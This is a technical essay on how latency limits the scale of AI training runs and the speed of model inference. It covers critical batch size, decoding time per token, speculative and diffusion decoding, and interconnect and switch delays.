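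The critical batch size does seem to grow, mainly with the amount of training data. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the batch size at which training takes 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. It was almost the same for large and small models trained on the same amount of data, but rose roughly as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. Bergsma and colleagues found nearly the same exponent with a different training setup. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also reports that the number of steps at a given batch size depends much more on the data than on model size.

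The forecast depends heavily on these exponents. The table compares three assumptions about batch size, all with layer counts that grow as N^0.27. The middle figure for the wall comes from applying Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula to the exponent that Zhang and colleagues found. The other figures come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper and Epoch AI's article.

| How the batch grows | Utilization falls at | Latency wall |
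|---|---|---|
| As computation^(1/6), the 2024 baseline | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| As data^0.47, from Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10³³ FLOP |
| As computation^0.33, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP |

The middle row has the best support. Bergsma and colleagues point out that DeepSeek fitted the batch size that gives the best model, not the critical batch size. They also found that the apparent link between batch size and computation comes from the amount of data. But the middle row is still a long extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues based their formula on experiments with billions of training tokens, while a run at the latency wall in Epoch AI's example would use 7,200 trillion. For that run, the formula gives a critical batch of about 500 million tokens.

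There is also some evidence that the critical batch size grows more slowly as training continues. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved versions of two models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, from different points in training. They trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The largest batch size that did no harm was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. If that were a permanent ceiling, latency would limit training runs to about 3 × 10³² FLOP for a model with 120 layers. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge, though, that larger batches might have caught up in a longer test.

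They also used the finding to speed up training. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better result with 43% fewer steps.

Labs now use much larger batches than Epoch AI's 4 million tokens. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) describes NVIDIA training runs with a standard batch of 25 million tokens. The paper compares optimizers, the rules that turn a gradient into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts the size of each weight's change separately, while Muon and SOAP treat each matrix of weights as a whole. Training with Muon and SOAP was stable at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's performance got worse.

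NVIDIA trained a model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens using two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. The Muon run used batches of 75 million tokens and the AdamW run used batches of 25 million, so the Muon run took about a third as many steps. The results were similar. The model trained with Muon scored 74.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and averaged 61.9 on coding, while the one trained with AdamW scored 73.4 and 62.2.

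In Epoch AI's formula, a batch of 100 million tokens raises the latency wall to about 10³⁴ FLOP. But the model that Khona and colleagues tested at that batch size was a mixture of experts, and each expert received only about 6% of the tokens. Most of the model's weights therefore learned from about 6 million tokens per step, and a model without experts may not train well with a batch of 100 million. Muon's advantage over AdamW may also shrink as batches grow. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that it narrowed at the largest batches for a model with 320 million weights.

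### Tokens per weight and number of layers

Labs often depart from the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per weight. Many train small models on far more, because small models are cheaper to run. The wall limits the number of tokens, because the tokens determine the number of steps. If a lab uses r tokens per weight, the most computation it can fit in is 6D²/r, where D is the 7,200 trillion tokens of the example. At 100 tokens per weight, this bound is five times lower than at 20.

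A lab could instead train a larger model on fewer tokens. Latency then sets no limit on the computation, but the lab gets a worse model for its money, so Epoch AI considers this an implausible way past the latency wall. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best choice depends on what determines training time. When training time depends on total computation divided by batch size, a small model with extra data can be faster, partly because more data allows larger batches. When it depends only on the number of steps, as it does near the wall, a large model with less data is faster.

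How depth, the number of layers, should grow with model size is less well understood. Hoffmann and colleagues used more layers in their larger models, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a curve to those choices. The curve gives about 770 layers for a model with 400 trillion weights, compared with 120 in Epoch AI's example. If depth followed this curve while the batch stayed at 4 million tokens, the latency wall would fall to about 85 trillion weights and 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect growth in batch size to roughly cancel out the growth in depth.

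But Hoffmann and colleagues never tested whether large models need that many layers. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a model from 151 to 604 million weights, once by widening its layers and once by adding more layers. Both versions gained equally from larger batches. If this also holds for very large models, labs could widen them instead of adding layers and avoid much of the extra latency.

### Do all the chips have to stay in step?

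The wall also depends on the assumption that every step uses weights that include all earlier updates. Training can meet this condition without all the chips being in one place. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, keeping the tensor and pipeline exchanges inside each group of chips and running only the data-parallel exchange between groups.

When sites exchange data once per step, bandwidth between them is a bigger problem than latency. Suppose a model with 10 trillion weights has to send 40 terabytes per step over a connection of 100 terabits per second. That takes 3.2 seconds each way, or about six seconds in total. If none of the transfer overlapped with computation, a step with six seconds of computation would take about twice as long.

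Low-communication training reduces this traffic. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then combine their overall changes and all continue from the resulting weights. In tests on small models in 2023, eight groups of chips that exchanged results every 500 steps did as well as groups that exchanged them at every step. However, running eight times as many steps in sequence produced a better model with the same amount of computation.

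DiLoCo can move the latency wall only by letting its copies of the model process more text in the same number of sequential steps, much as a larger batch does. It can't remove the wall, because each copy still has to go through its layers and steps in order.

### What a slower network does to real training runs

*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) examines how latency affects existing systems. The team, mostly from ETH Zurich and Microsoft, recorded AI workloads on the Swiss supercomputer Alps and on a Microsoft cluster. The largest workload used 4,096 GPUs to train Grok-1, xAI's mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion weights.

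From each recording, the researchers worked out which calculations and messages had to wait for which others. They then calculated the shortest possible running time at different network speeds, keeping the order of operations and the computing times as recorded. Solving the Grok problem in one piece would have taken an estimated 34 terabytes of memory, so they solved each distinct type of exchange once and reused the answer. One step of a small Llama model, for example, had 202 exchanges but only 15 types. The calculated times differed from those of measured Grok runs of different sizes by about 9% on average.

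Latency had a negligible effect on training either Grok or Llama 70B within the range of 1 to 50 microseconds typical of today's specialised networks. Bandwidth mattered much more for Llama, which took nearly 30 times as long per step at 20 gigabits per second, a tenth of what the Alps network provides.

Raising latency to 1 millisecond increased the calculated time for a Grok training step on 4,096 GPUs from about 11 seconds to 31. On 16 GPUs, the same change added less than 0.3%. In the 4,096-GPU run, the longest chain of dependent operations included about 22,500 messages between servers. Those messages take 0.09 seconds at 4 microseconds each, less than 1% of the step, but 22.5 seconds at 1 millisecond each.

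A delay of 1 millisecond corresponds to about 200 kilometres of fibre between every pair of servers. Nobody would build a cluster that way, because data parallelism can limit long-distance messages to one exchange per step. Engineers could also choose communication methods with shorter chains of messages, which the calculation doesn't allow for. But the calculation leaves out congestion, so a real network with that delay could take longer than 31 seconds. By Amdahl's law, latency would matter more with faster chips.

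### How close are the limits in 2026?

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and expected runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸, 400 times as much, in around three years. At the growth rate it cites, four to five times per year, this would take closer to four years. If growth has continued at that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 use about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly 20 times below the point where the simulated H100s start to lose efficiency, and 20,000 times below the original latency wall. These figures don't cover reinforcement learning, which also has to wait for the model to generate text.

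Electricity and money are likely to run short before latency limits the size of a training run. Van Berkel describes a one-gigawatt data centre as 8,000 racks, each capable of 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At the 40 to 70% utilization he reports for large training runs, it would perform 1.2 to 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Reaching 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in the same time would take around a thousand such data centres, which would use between a quarter and a half of the world's electricity. Even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

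## How fast can a single model think?

In training, labs can offset a few microseconds of waiting by processing more text in each step. That doesn't work for a single chain of reasoning, because a model writes it one token at a time.

### What the chips read for each token

A language model ends each pass through its layers by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The next pass can't start until the software has picked one of those tokens and fed it back into the first layer.

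In each pass, the chips read the active weights, which are the ones used for the current token. A model without experts uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That is still far too many to fit in the SRAM of a few dozen GPUs, so the chips have to fetch the active weights from HBM for every token.

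The chips also read the stored context for each new token. An attention block compares the new token with all the earlier ones, and the system keeps some intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the cache at 70 kilobytes per token of context for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. After 100,000 tokens, the chips have to read 7 gigabytes of context per new token for DeepSeek-V3 and 52 gigabytes for Llama, so a model slows down as its chain of reasoning gets longer.

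### The time per token

A rough formula for the speed of decoding adds the time for reading to the time for waiting:

time per token = bytes read / total memory bandwidth + layers × exchanges per layer × latency per exchange

Suppose a rack of 72 GPUs runs DeepSeek-V3 for a single user. Each GPU reads 8 terabytes per second, each weight takes one byte, and each of the 61 layers needs two all-reduces. Together the GPUs read 576 terabytes per second, so reading the 37 gigabytes of active weights takes 64 microseconds per token. The 122 all-reduces add their latency to that.

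| Latency of one all-reduce | Waiting per token | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64 microseconds | 15,600 |
| 1 microsecond | 122 microseconds | 186 microseconds | 5,400 |
| 5 microseconds | 610 microseconds | 674 microseconds | 1,500 |
| 32 microseconds, as on the eight B300s | 3,904 microseconds | 3,968 microseconds | 250 |

At 5 microseconds per all-reduce, the GPUs spend 90% of the time waiting. Doubling the number of GPUs would save 32 microseconds per token, a gain of 5%, but only if the latency didn't rise with the size of the group. A model with half as many layers, each twice as large, would run 1.8 times as fast on the same rack.

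The formula leaves out the stored context, which would add 12 microseconds at 100,000 tokens. It also leaves out the arithmetic, which takes less than a microsecond, and the time to start each piece of work on a GPU, which matters much more. It assumes that all 72 GPUs read equal shares at full speed. In a mixture-of-experts model, this requires splitting every expert across the whole rack, because otherwise the few GPUs that hold the chosen experts do most of the reading while the others wait.

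These simplifications make the result too optimistic, but another makes it too pessimistic. The formula adds reading time to waiting time, although a GPU could fetch some of the next layer's weights during an all-reduce. It can't do this for the experts' weights, because the router hasn't chosen the experts yet.

### Two problems, neither of them arithmetic

Ma and Patterson also name memory and latency as the two problems of decoding. They wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models, although decoding and training make very different demands on a chip. Google now has separate TPUs for training and for running models, as Hamidou Dia of Google Cloud says in Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse*.

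Before large language models, a trained model usually ran on a single chip. Only training needed a large network of chips, so engineers designed those networks for bandwidth. Language models now need many chips just to hold their weights, and the small messages those chips exchange during decoding depend more on latency than on bandwidth.

Ma and Patterson expect current trends to make this worse. Mixtures of experts and long contexts take up more memory, so a model needs more chips, and messages between them pass through more switches. Reasoning models also write long chains of thought before they answer, so any delay per token is repeated many more times.

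### How fast could today's hardware go?

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) calculates speed limits for several models and kinds of hardware. Its method, LIMINAL, is a more detailed version of the formula above. It takes the longer of the arithmetic time and the reading time, then adds the waiting time. It assumes three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16.

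In a talk, Karu Sankaralingam, a member of the NVIDIA team, gave these single-user limits for chips with HBM3 memory.

| Model | Tokens per second on 8 chips | Tokens per second on 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 381 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80 | 780 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 522 | 2,400 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with 5 billion active weights | 3,200 | 5,000 |

In the talk *Serving Intelligence*, Sankaralingam said that established technology could easily reach 5,000 tokens per second. The first version of the paper gave a much lower limit for DeepSeek-V3, 661 tokens per second on 128 chips, because it counted all the weights for every token instead of only the active ones.

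For Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips, waiting takes about 570 of the 1,290 microseconds per token. More bandwidth therefore has diminishing returns, and Davies and colleagues found that four times the bandwidth gives about three times the speed. Using many chips can be faster even when they exchange data slowly. According to the formula, 128 chips with a latency of 10 microseconds still generate about 220 tokens per second, compared with 80 for 8 chips with a latency of 0.2 microseconds.

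The first version of LIMINAL did poorly when Davies and colleagues checked it. It predicted that an H100 would multiply a vector by a large matrix in 146 microseconds, but the chip took 736. They attributed most of the difference to the time needed to start the work and to poor support for fetching data in advance. A detailed simulation of a commercial chip also gave lower speeds for whole models than LIMINAL had predicted. For Llama 70B, it gave 463 tokens per second instead of 1,053.

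The revised version of *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) reports that its formula has an average error of 7.6% compared with language models running on existing hardware. This is good evidence for the formula's structure but weaker evidence for the limits, which assume that 128 chips can exchange data in 1.5 microseconds. The paper's first version took that figure from specialised low-latency chips, and exchanges timed on today's GPU servers take several times as long.

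Davies and colleagues conclude that going far beyond 10,000 tokens per second will take new algorithms as well as better hardware. The algorithms would have to shrink the model or its context, or produce several tokens at once.

### How fast do leading models run?

Leading models are much slower than this on ordinary accelerators. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, on its page *Anthropic*, lists Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, at 42 tokens per second on its highest setting and 24 on the next. It measured 69 for the earlier Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5 writes 53 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seems to be similar. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* lists it at up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras's wafer-scale machines, up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54.

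A model generates tokens more slowly than the chip's memory speed would allow, partly because starting work on the GPU takes time. *The Physical AI Inference Gap* by josefchen examines a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, running for one user on one H100. The chip could read the 13.16 gigabytes of weights in the model's blocks in 3.93 milliseconds, but each token takes 14.83 milliseconds. None of this is network latency, since only one chip is involved. Each layer requires about ten small pieces of work, called kernels, and launching a kernel can take longer than running it.

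Faster memory doesn't shorten kernel launches. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, the paper on these tests, reports that the same model reached 81% of its theoretical speed on NVIDIA's L4, a cheap GPU, but only 27% on the H100. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but ran the model less than four times as fast. Recording the whole sequence of kernels and launching it as one unit made the model run 26% faster on the H100 but only 3% faster on the L4.

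The overhead persists on newer chips. LMSYS (2026), an organisation that develops software for running language models, examined single-user decoding on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Even after engineers had hidden the CPU's work, each step still had several hundred kernels of 1.5 to 6 microseconds. At 3 microseconds each, 400 kernels would take 1.2 milliseconds, which alone would limit a model to about 830 steps per second without further improvements. Engineers can reduce this time by merging kernels or letting one prepare to start before the previous one has finished.

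### Why operators choose to run models slowly

A company that runs a model for paying customers usually processes a batch of users together instead of giving one user a whole rack. The users in a batch share each read of the model's weights, but each has a separate context, so every extra user adds to the data that must be read.

In LIMINAL's results for Llama 3.1 405B with contexts of 128,000 tokens, 128 chips could give one user 743 tokens per second. The same chips could instead serve about 380 users at 42 tokens per second each, for a total of 16,000 tokens per second. Each user's speed falls by a factor of 18, but the company running the chips has over 20 times as many tokens to sell.

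LIMINAL's results for full batches repeatedly show 42 tokens per second, whatever the model. The simulated chips have 96 gigabytes of memory and read 4 terabytes per second. Once weights and contexts fill the memory, each step has to read all of it, which takes 24 milliseconds and allows about 42 steps per second. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of personal notes, applies the same reasoning to NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. Reading their 288 gigabytes at 20 terabytes per second takes about 15 milliseconds, and the notes put the time at around 20 milliseconds for many generations of HBM. An operator gains nothing from slower steps, because no more users fit into memory.

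Steps of 15 to 24 milliseconds give about 42 to 67 tokens per second, which is close to the measured speeds of the leading models. Their makers don't publish batch sizes, so the match could be partly chance. But it suggests that cost limits these speeds more than the hardware does.

Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches to use a chip fully. In each layer of DeepSeek-V3, the router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an expert processes on average one token in 32. An H100 needs around 320 users to stay fully busy on a matrix in an ordinary model, so it would need about 10,000 to stay fully busy on an expert.

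With large batches, the bandwidth between chips can matter more than latency. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates a speed limit for a system in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts and back. This exchange takes 121 microseconds over network cards that carry 50 gigabytes per second. The system alternates between two batches to keep its chips busy, so each of the 61 layers takes twice that long, and the limit is 67 tokens per second. In a 72-GPU rack with a bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second, the limit rises to about 1,200. DeepSeek's engineers call that figure purely theoretical. It also ignores latency, which at a few microseconds would be comparable to the 6.7 microseconds each exchange would take at that bandwidth.

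Serving the first few dozen users at once slows the model only slightly for each of them, because reading the weights still takes most of the time. For Llama 3 70B with short contexts, Davies and colleagues found that serving enough users to lower each one's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second produced nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

Customers can now pay for higher speed, possibly through smaller batches. In February 2026, Anthropic offered a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 with 2.5 times the speed at up to six times the price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For the later Opus 5, the same gain in speed only doubled the price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also lists fast mode at twice the standard price, and work that can wait at half the standard price. Speed is worth paying for when a model works as an agent, because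 each call to the model must wait for the previous call's result. An agent that writes 500 tokens in each of 200 successive calls takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens per second and 13 minutes at 2.5 times that speed.

### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass through the large model. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all in parallel, as it would process a prompt, and keeps those before the first one it rejects, which it replaces with a token of its own. The usual acceptance rule leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged, so the text is no worse.

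If each guess has a chance a of being accepted and the small model makes k guesses at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and four guesses, the formula gives 3.4 tokens. Even unlimited guesses would give only 5, because eventually one is wrong. The formula treats the guesses as independent, but real text has easy and hard stretches. Repetitive computer code is easier to guess than the decisive step of a proof.

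DeepSeek-V3 has an extra layer that guesses one token ahead. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that the model accepts 80 to 90% of these guesses and generates text 1.8 times as fast as without them.

For a single user, checking a few extra guessed tokens adds almost no time, because the chips have to read the weights anyway and their arithmetic units are mostly idle. In a mixture of experts, though, five tokens may go to as many as 40 different experts in a layer instead of 8, so the chips have more weights to read. With a large batch, the arithmetic units have less spare capacity, and wrong guesses use up some of what other users need.

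Diffusion language models generate a block of tokens together instead of one at a time. They start with blank or random tokens and improve all of them over several passes. If a block of 256 tokens needs 16 passes, the model produces an average of 16 tokens per pass. Ma and Patterson point out that diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic, which chipmakers can supply more easily than memory bandwidth or low latency.

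In June 2026, Inception's diffusion model Mercury 2 was the fastest of 87 models in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a ranking based on Artificial Analysis's measurements. It generated 1,075 tokens per second, compared with 358 for the next fastest model, GPT-OSS-120B. Such comparisons don't separate the effect of diffusion from the effects of model size and hardware, and most of the models at the top of the ranking are small and built for speed.

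A diffusion model still has to run its passes in order. How much speed it gains depends on the text. It can fix many words of a routine paragraph at once, but if each step of a calculation needs the result of the last, a model that fixes all the steps at once has to guess results it hasn't worked out yet. Running more passes solves this but loses some of the speed.

### When training has to wait for thinking

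Decoding speed also affects how labs train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a set of tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls generating these attempts a critical bottleneck. A lab can produce more attempts with more chips, but that doesn't make a single long attempt finish sooner.

At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of a million tokens takes 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. If every training step has to wait for such an attempt, 1,000 steps take 116 days, not counting the time spent updating the weights or running programs that the model calls. A six-month run would have room for about 1,550 steps, or only 155 if each attempt were ten million tokens long.

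Labs can avoid most of this waiting with asynchronous training, in which some chips keep generating attempts while others update the weights using the attempts that have finished. The generating chips pick up the new weights from time to time, even in the middle of an attempt, so a slow attempt no longer holds up the rest.

The drawback is that some of the training data comes from an outdated model. If the lab updates the weights every ten minutes, an attempt that takes 2.8 hours starts about 17 versions before it finishes. Training can correct for this by weighting each token by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it than the old one was, but the correction gets noisier as the two models become more different.

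Asynchronous training also can't shorten the wait for an attempt's result. The lab has to wait 2.8 hours to find out whether a million-token plan worked. If each useful attempt depends on the result of the one before, 1,000 rounds still take 116 days. Nobody knows how many such rounds a model needs. Larger batches may reduce the number, as they do in ordinary training. A lab can also get results sooner by teaching many skills with shorter tasks or scoring an attempt partway through.

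A model that generates 1,500 tokens per second finishes a million-token attempt in 11 minutes, so 1,000 sequential rounds of attempts take less than eight days. A lab might use smaller batches in training than in a public service to reach that speed, although it would then get fewer attempts from the same chips.

### Transistors and neurons

Before language models, some writers on AI risk argued that machines could think vastly faster than people because electronic components are so fast. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times per second and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second. He argued that a brain a million times as fast was physically possible, which would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom similarly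 compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times per second, with processors that run at 2 billion cycles per second, a ratio of ten million.

The comparison looks different for a whole system. This table compares Bostrom's figures with those for the rack in the example, where each all-reduce takes 5 microseconds. The distance is 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain.

| | Brain | Electronic component | Model running on the rack |
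|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 5 milliseconds between a neuron's signals | 0.5 nanoseconds per clock cycle | 11 microseconds per layer |
| One message | 1.25 milliseconds at 120 metres per second | 0.5 nanoseconds at the speed of light | 5 microseconds per all-reduce |
| Advantage over the brain | | 10 million and 2.5 million | 450 and 250 |

A chip loses several factors of ten in speed because it doesn't have a separate circuit for every weight. A brain stores its memories in the connections between neurons, where it uses them, and billions of neurons work at the same time. GPUs have to fetch their weights and combine their results in every layer.

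At 50 tokens per second, a model with 61 layers takes about a third of a millisecond per layer, which is only 15 times faster than a neuron's signals. It also writes 15 times as fast as a person talks, since people speak about 150 words per minute, or a little over 3 tokens per second. The rack in the example would be 450 times as fast as speech.

To generate text a million times faster than people speak, a model would have to produce more than 3 million tokens per second. A model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers, would then have 5 nanoseconds for each layer. An H100 takes about 20 nanoseconds to read its nearest cache and 380 to read its HBM, and a signal travels only a metre through glass fibre in 5 nanoseconds. No arrangement of today's chips could run such a model at that speed.

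Yudkowsky's claim was about what physics allows, not about transformers on GPUs, so this doesn't refute it. Other machines could keep their weights in the circuits that use them, and other models could need far fewer sequential steps. But to estimate how fast such machines would think, one needs to know how far their data has to travel and how many steps depend on one another, as well as how fast their transistors switch.

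Words per second is an uncertain measure of thinking speed. A model can process a long report much faster than a person can read it, because it takes in all the tokens in parallel, but it may also write out many steps that an expert would skip. If a model needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem, it takes about 33 minutes at 50 tokens per second, roughly as long as an expert who solves it in half an hour.

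## How much do shorter and faster links between chips help?

When the 72-GPU rack in the example above runs DeepSeek-V3 for one user and each all-reduce takes 5 microseconds, its GPUs spend 90% of the time waiting for each other's messages. Shorter cables would barely reduce this wait, because a message spends very little of its transit time in a cable.

### From one GPU to another

Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues (2026), in *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, timed a value sent from one NVIDIA B300 to another and back through a single switch. The round trip took 1.61 microseconds, or about 800 nanoseconds each way. They divide the one-way trip like this:

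| Part of the trip | Nanoseconds |
|---|---|
| From a core to the GPU's L2 cache | 70 |
| Sending from the GPU's port | 30 |
| Two cables | 20 |
| The switch | 300 |
| Receiving at the second GPU's port | 70 |
| Translating memory addresses | 250 |
| From the L2 cache to a core | 70 |
| Total | 810 |

The total is based on a measurement, but the split is partly guesswork. Thürmer and colleagues also tried switch latencies of 200 and 500 nanoseconds, adjusting the time for address translation to keep the total the same.

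Error correction accounts for part of the delay at each receiver. Fast links garble some bits, so the sender adds check data to every block, and the receiver must collect a whole block before repairing it. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Tries To Kill InfiniBand And NVSwitch With One Ethernet Stone* gives a delay of 86 to 130 nanoseconds for a switch from 2015 and attributes the rise in delays since then to error correction. Broadcom (2025) gives about 250 nanoseconds for Tomahawk Ultra, a switch for AI racks. Later slides from Broadcom (2026) list a shorter error-correcting code for links inside such systems. The usual Ethernet code has blocks of 5,440 bits, which take 13.6 nanoseconds to arrive at 400 gigabits per second. The shorter code halves that time but repairs fewer errors.

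Putting a message onto the wire, called serialization, also takes time. For one token, Llama 3 70B exchanges 16 kilobytes, which would take 18 nanoseconds at a B300's link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. Small transfers rarely reach that speed. *Move the Query, Not the Cache* (2026) reports that an H100 moved a single block of data at 21 gigabytes per second over its links to a neighbouring GPU, slightly slower than over a network card to another server. The GPU couldn't issue the pieces of the transfer fast enough to benefit from the faster link.

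Software often takes longer than all of this combined. *Dion3* (2026) reports that an exchange among four H100s takes at least about 25 microseconds, including the 15 to 17 that the CPU needs to start it.

*Every Microsecond Matters* calculates that an all-reduce on NVIDIA's GB200 could take as little as 1.4 microseconds: 0.3 for a GPU to read its data from the L2 cache, 0.8 to write it into the other GPUs' memory, and 0.3 to read what has arrived. The standard ring method took 11.0 microseconds on four GPUs. Faster existing methods still use barriers, at which every GPU waits until all the others have signalled that they are ready. Each barrier takes more than a microsecond, and many methods need two.

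The team removed the barriers by sending a marker with each piece of data, so the receiver can tell when the data has arrived. This cut the all-reduce to 2.37 microseconds. Llama 3.1 70B needs 160 all-reduces per token, so the change should save about 1.4 milliseconds per token. The measured time per token fell by 8.7%.

The same improvement helps a fast single-user system much more. The table applies the earlier formula for time per token to DeepSeek-V3 on 72 GPUs.

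| All-reduce | Latency | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard library, as on the eight B300s | 32 microseconds | 250 |
| New software, as measured on 64 GPUs | 2.4 microseconds | 2,800 |
| Minimum on the same hardware | 1.4 microseconds | 4,300 |
| The same, with almost no delay in the switch | 1.1 microseconds | 5,000 |

Better software gives an elevenfold gain here, and everything after that gives less than a twofold gain. For training, even a tenfold cut in latency would matter only for runs far larger than today's.

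The remaining delay is mostly inside the chips and the switch. In the breakdown for the B300, address translation and the trips to and from the L2 cache take 390 nanoseconds, more than the switch takes. Ma and Patterson propose that accelerators write small incoming messages straight into on-chip SRAM instead of HBM, and that designers place the arithmetic units close to the network port.

### Why the fastest links end at the rack

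The GB300 NVL72, NVIDIA's rack of 72 B300-class GPUs, is a typical scale-up network. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that each GPU has one port for each of the rack's 18 switch chips, so any GPU can reach any other through one switch. The links carry 130 terabytes per second in total.

Copper wiring limits the size of such a system because the faster a signal alternates, the more of it the wire and its insulation absorb. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) gives the reach of a plain copper cable as about 1 metre at 224 gigabits per second per pair of wires, and tens of centimetres at twice that rate. Retimers, which clean up and resend the signal along the way, extend the reach but use power and add delay.

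*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) surveys eleven families of scale-up networks. Most of the largest ones use optical links to extend beyond a rack.

| System | Accelerators | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX-1 (2016) | 8 | Direct links between some pairs |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 72 | One level of switches |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | Two levels of switches, all optical |
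| NVIDIA Vera Rubin Ultra NVL576 (announced) | 576 | Two levels of switches |
| UALink and SUE (published standards) | Up to 1,024 | One level of switches |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 9,216 | A three-dimensional grid |

Xu and colleagues calculate how fast these networks have to be for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and two exchanges per layer. If each token may take 10 to 25 milliseconds, and communication may take a tenth of that, each exchange must finish within 4 to 10 microseconds. Good software on a current rack already meets this target. At 1,000 tokens per second, however, keeping communication to a tenth of the time allows only 0.4 microseconds per exchange, which is less than the minimum on a GB200.

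Larger groups of GPUs also lose time waiting for the slowest GPU. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) analysed about 300,000 exchanges during the training of four language models. GPUs with identical work reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In a group of eight, this waiting took up nearly 40% of the communication time for tensor parallelism.

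Most of the difference came from matrix multiplications that ran slightly faster on some GPUs than on others, possibly because each GPU adjusts its own clock speed. Holding the clock speeds constant reduced the waiting but slowed training by up to 14%. Devraj and colleagues fitted a model to these measurements. In their model, going from 72 to 144 GPUs adds as much communication time as doubling every GPU's bandwidth removes. Multiplications in decoding are much shorter, so the gaps between GPUs are probably smaller too, but even small gaps can matter when an exchange takes 2 microseconds.

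Ma and Patterson suggest that when a message is late, the chip could use an earlier result or made-up data instead of waiting, as long as the model's answers stay good enough.

### Several pieces of silicon in one package

The machines that print chips can expose an area of at most about 858 square millimetres at a time, so manufacturers build larger processors by joining several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package with thousands of very short wires. Xu and colleagues give delays of a few to tens of nanoseconds for networks inside a chip, package or board, compared with 800 nanoseconds between two B300s. The two halves of NVIDIA's B200 exchange up to 10 terabytes per second, over five times as much as the B200's links to other GPUs can carry.

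A larger package holds more of the model, so fewer messages have to leave it, but the distances inside it are longer. *NUNA* (2026) timed messages between GPUs on three AMD systems and found that the gap between the fastest and slowest cores widened as the packages got bigger. An all-reduce can't finish until its slowest message arrives, so this unevenness cancels part of the gain.

Marvell says switches have the same problem, and that those built from several pieces of silicon have longer delays and use more power than those built from one, like its 102.4-terabit T100. Marvell is promoting its own product, and even the T100 has a delay of about 400 nanoseconds.

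### Fewer hops

Linking every accelerator directly to every other would avoid switches. Eight accelerators would need 7 links each, or 28 in total. With 72, each would need 71 links, for a total of 2,556, and each link would get only a small share of the chip's bandwidth.

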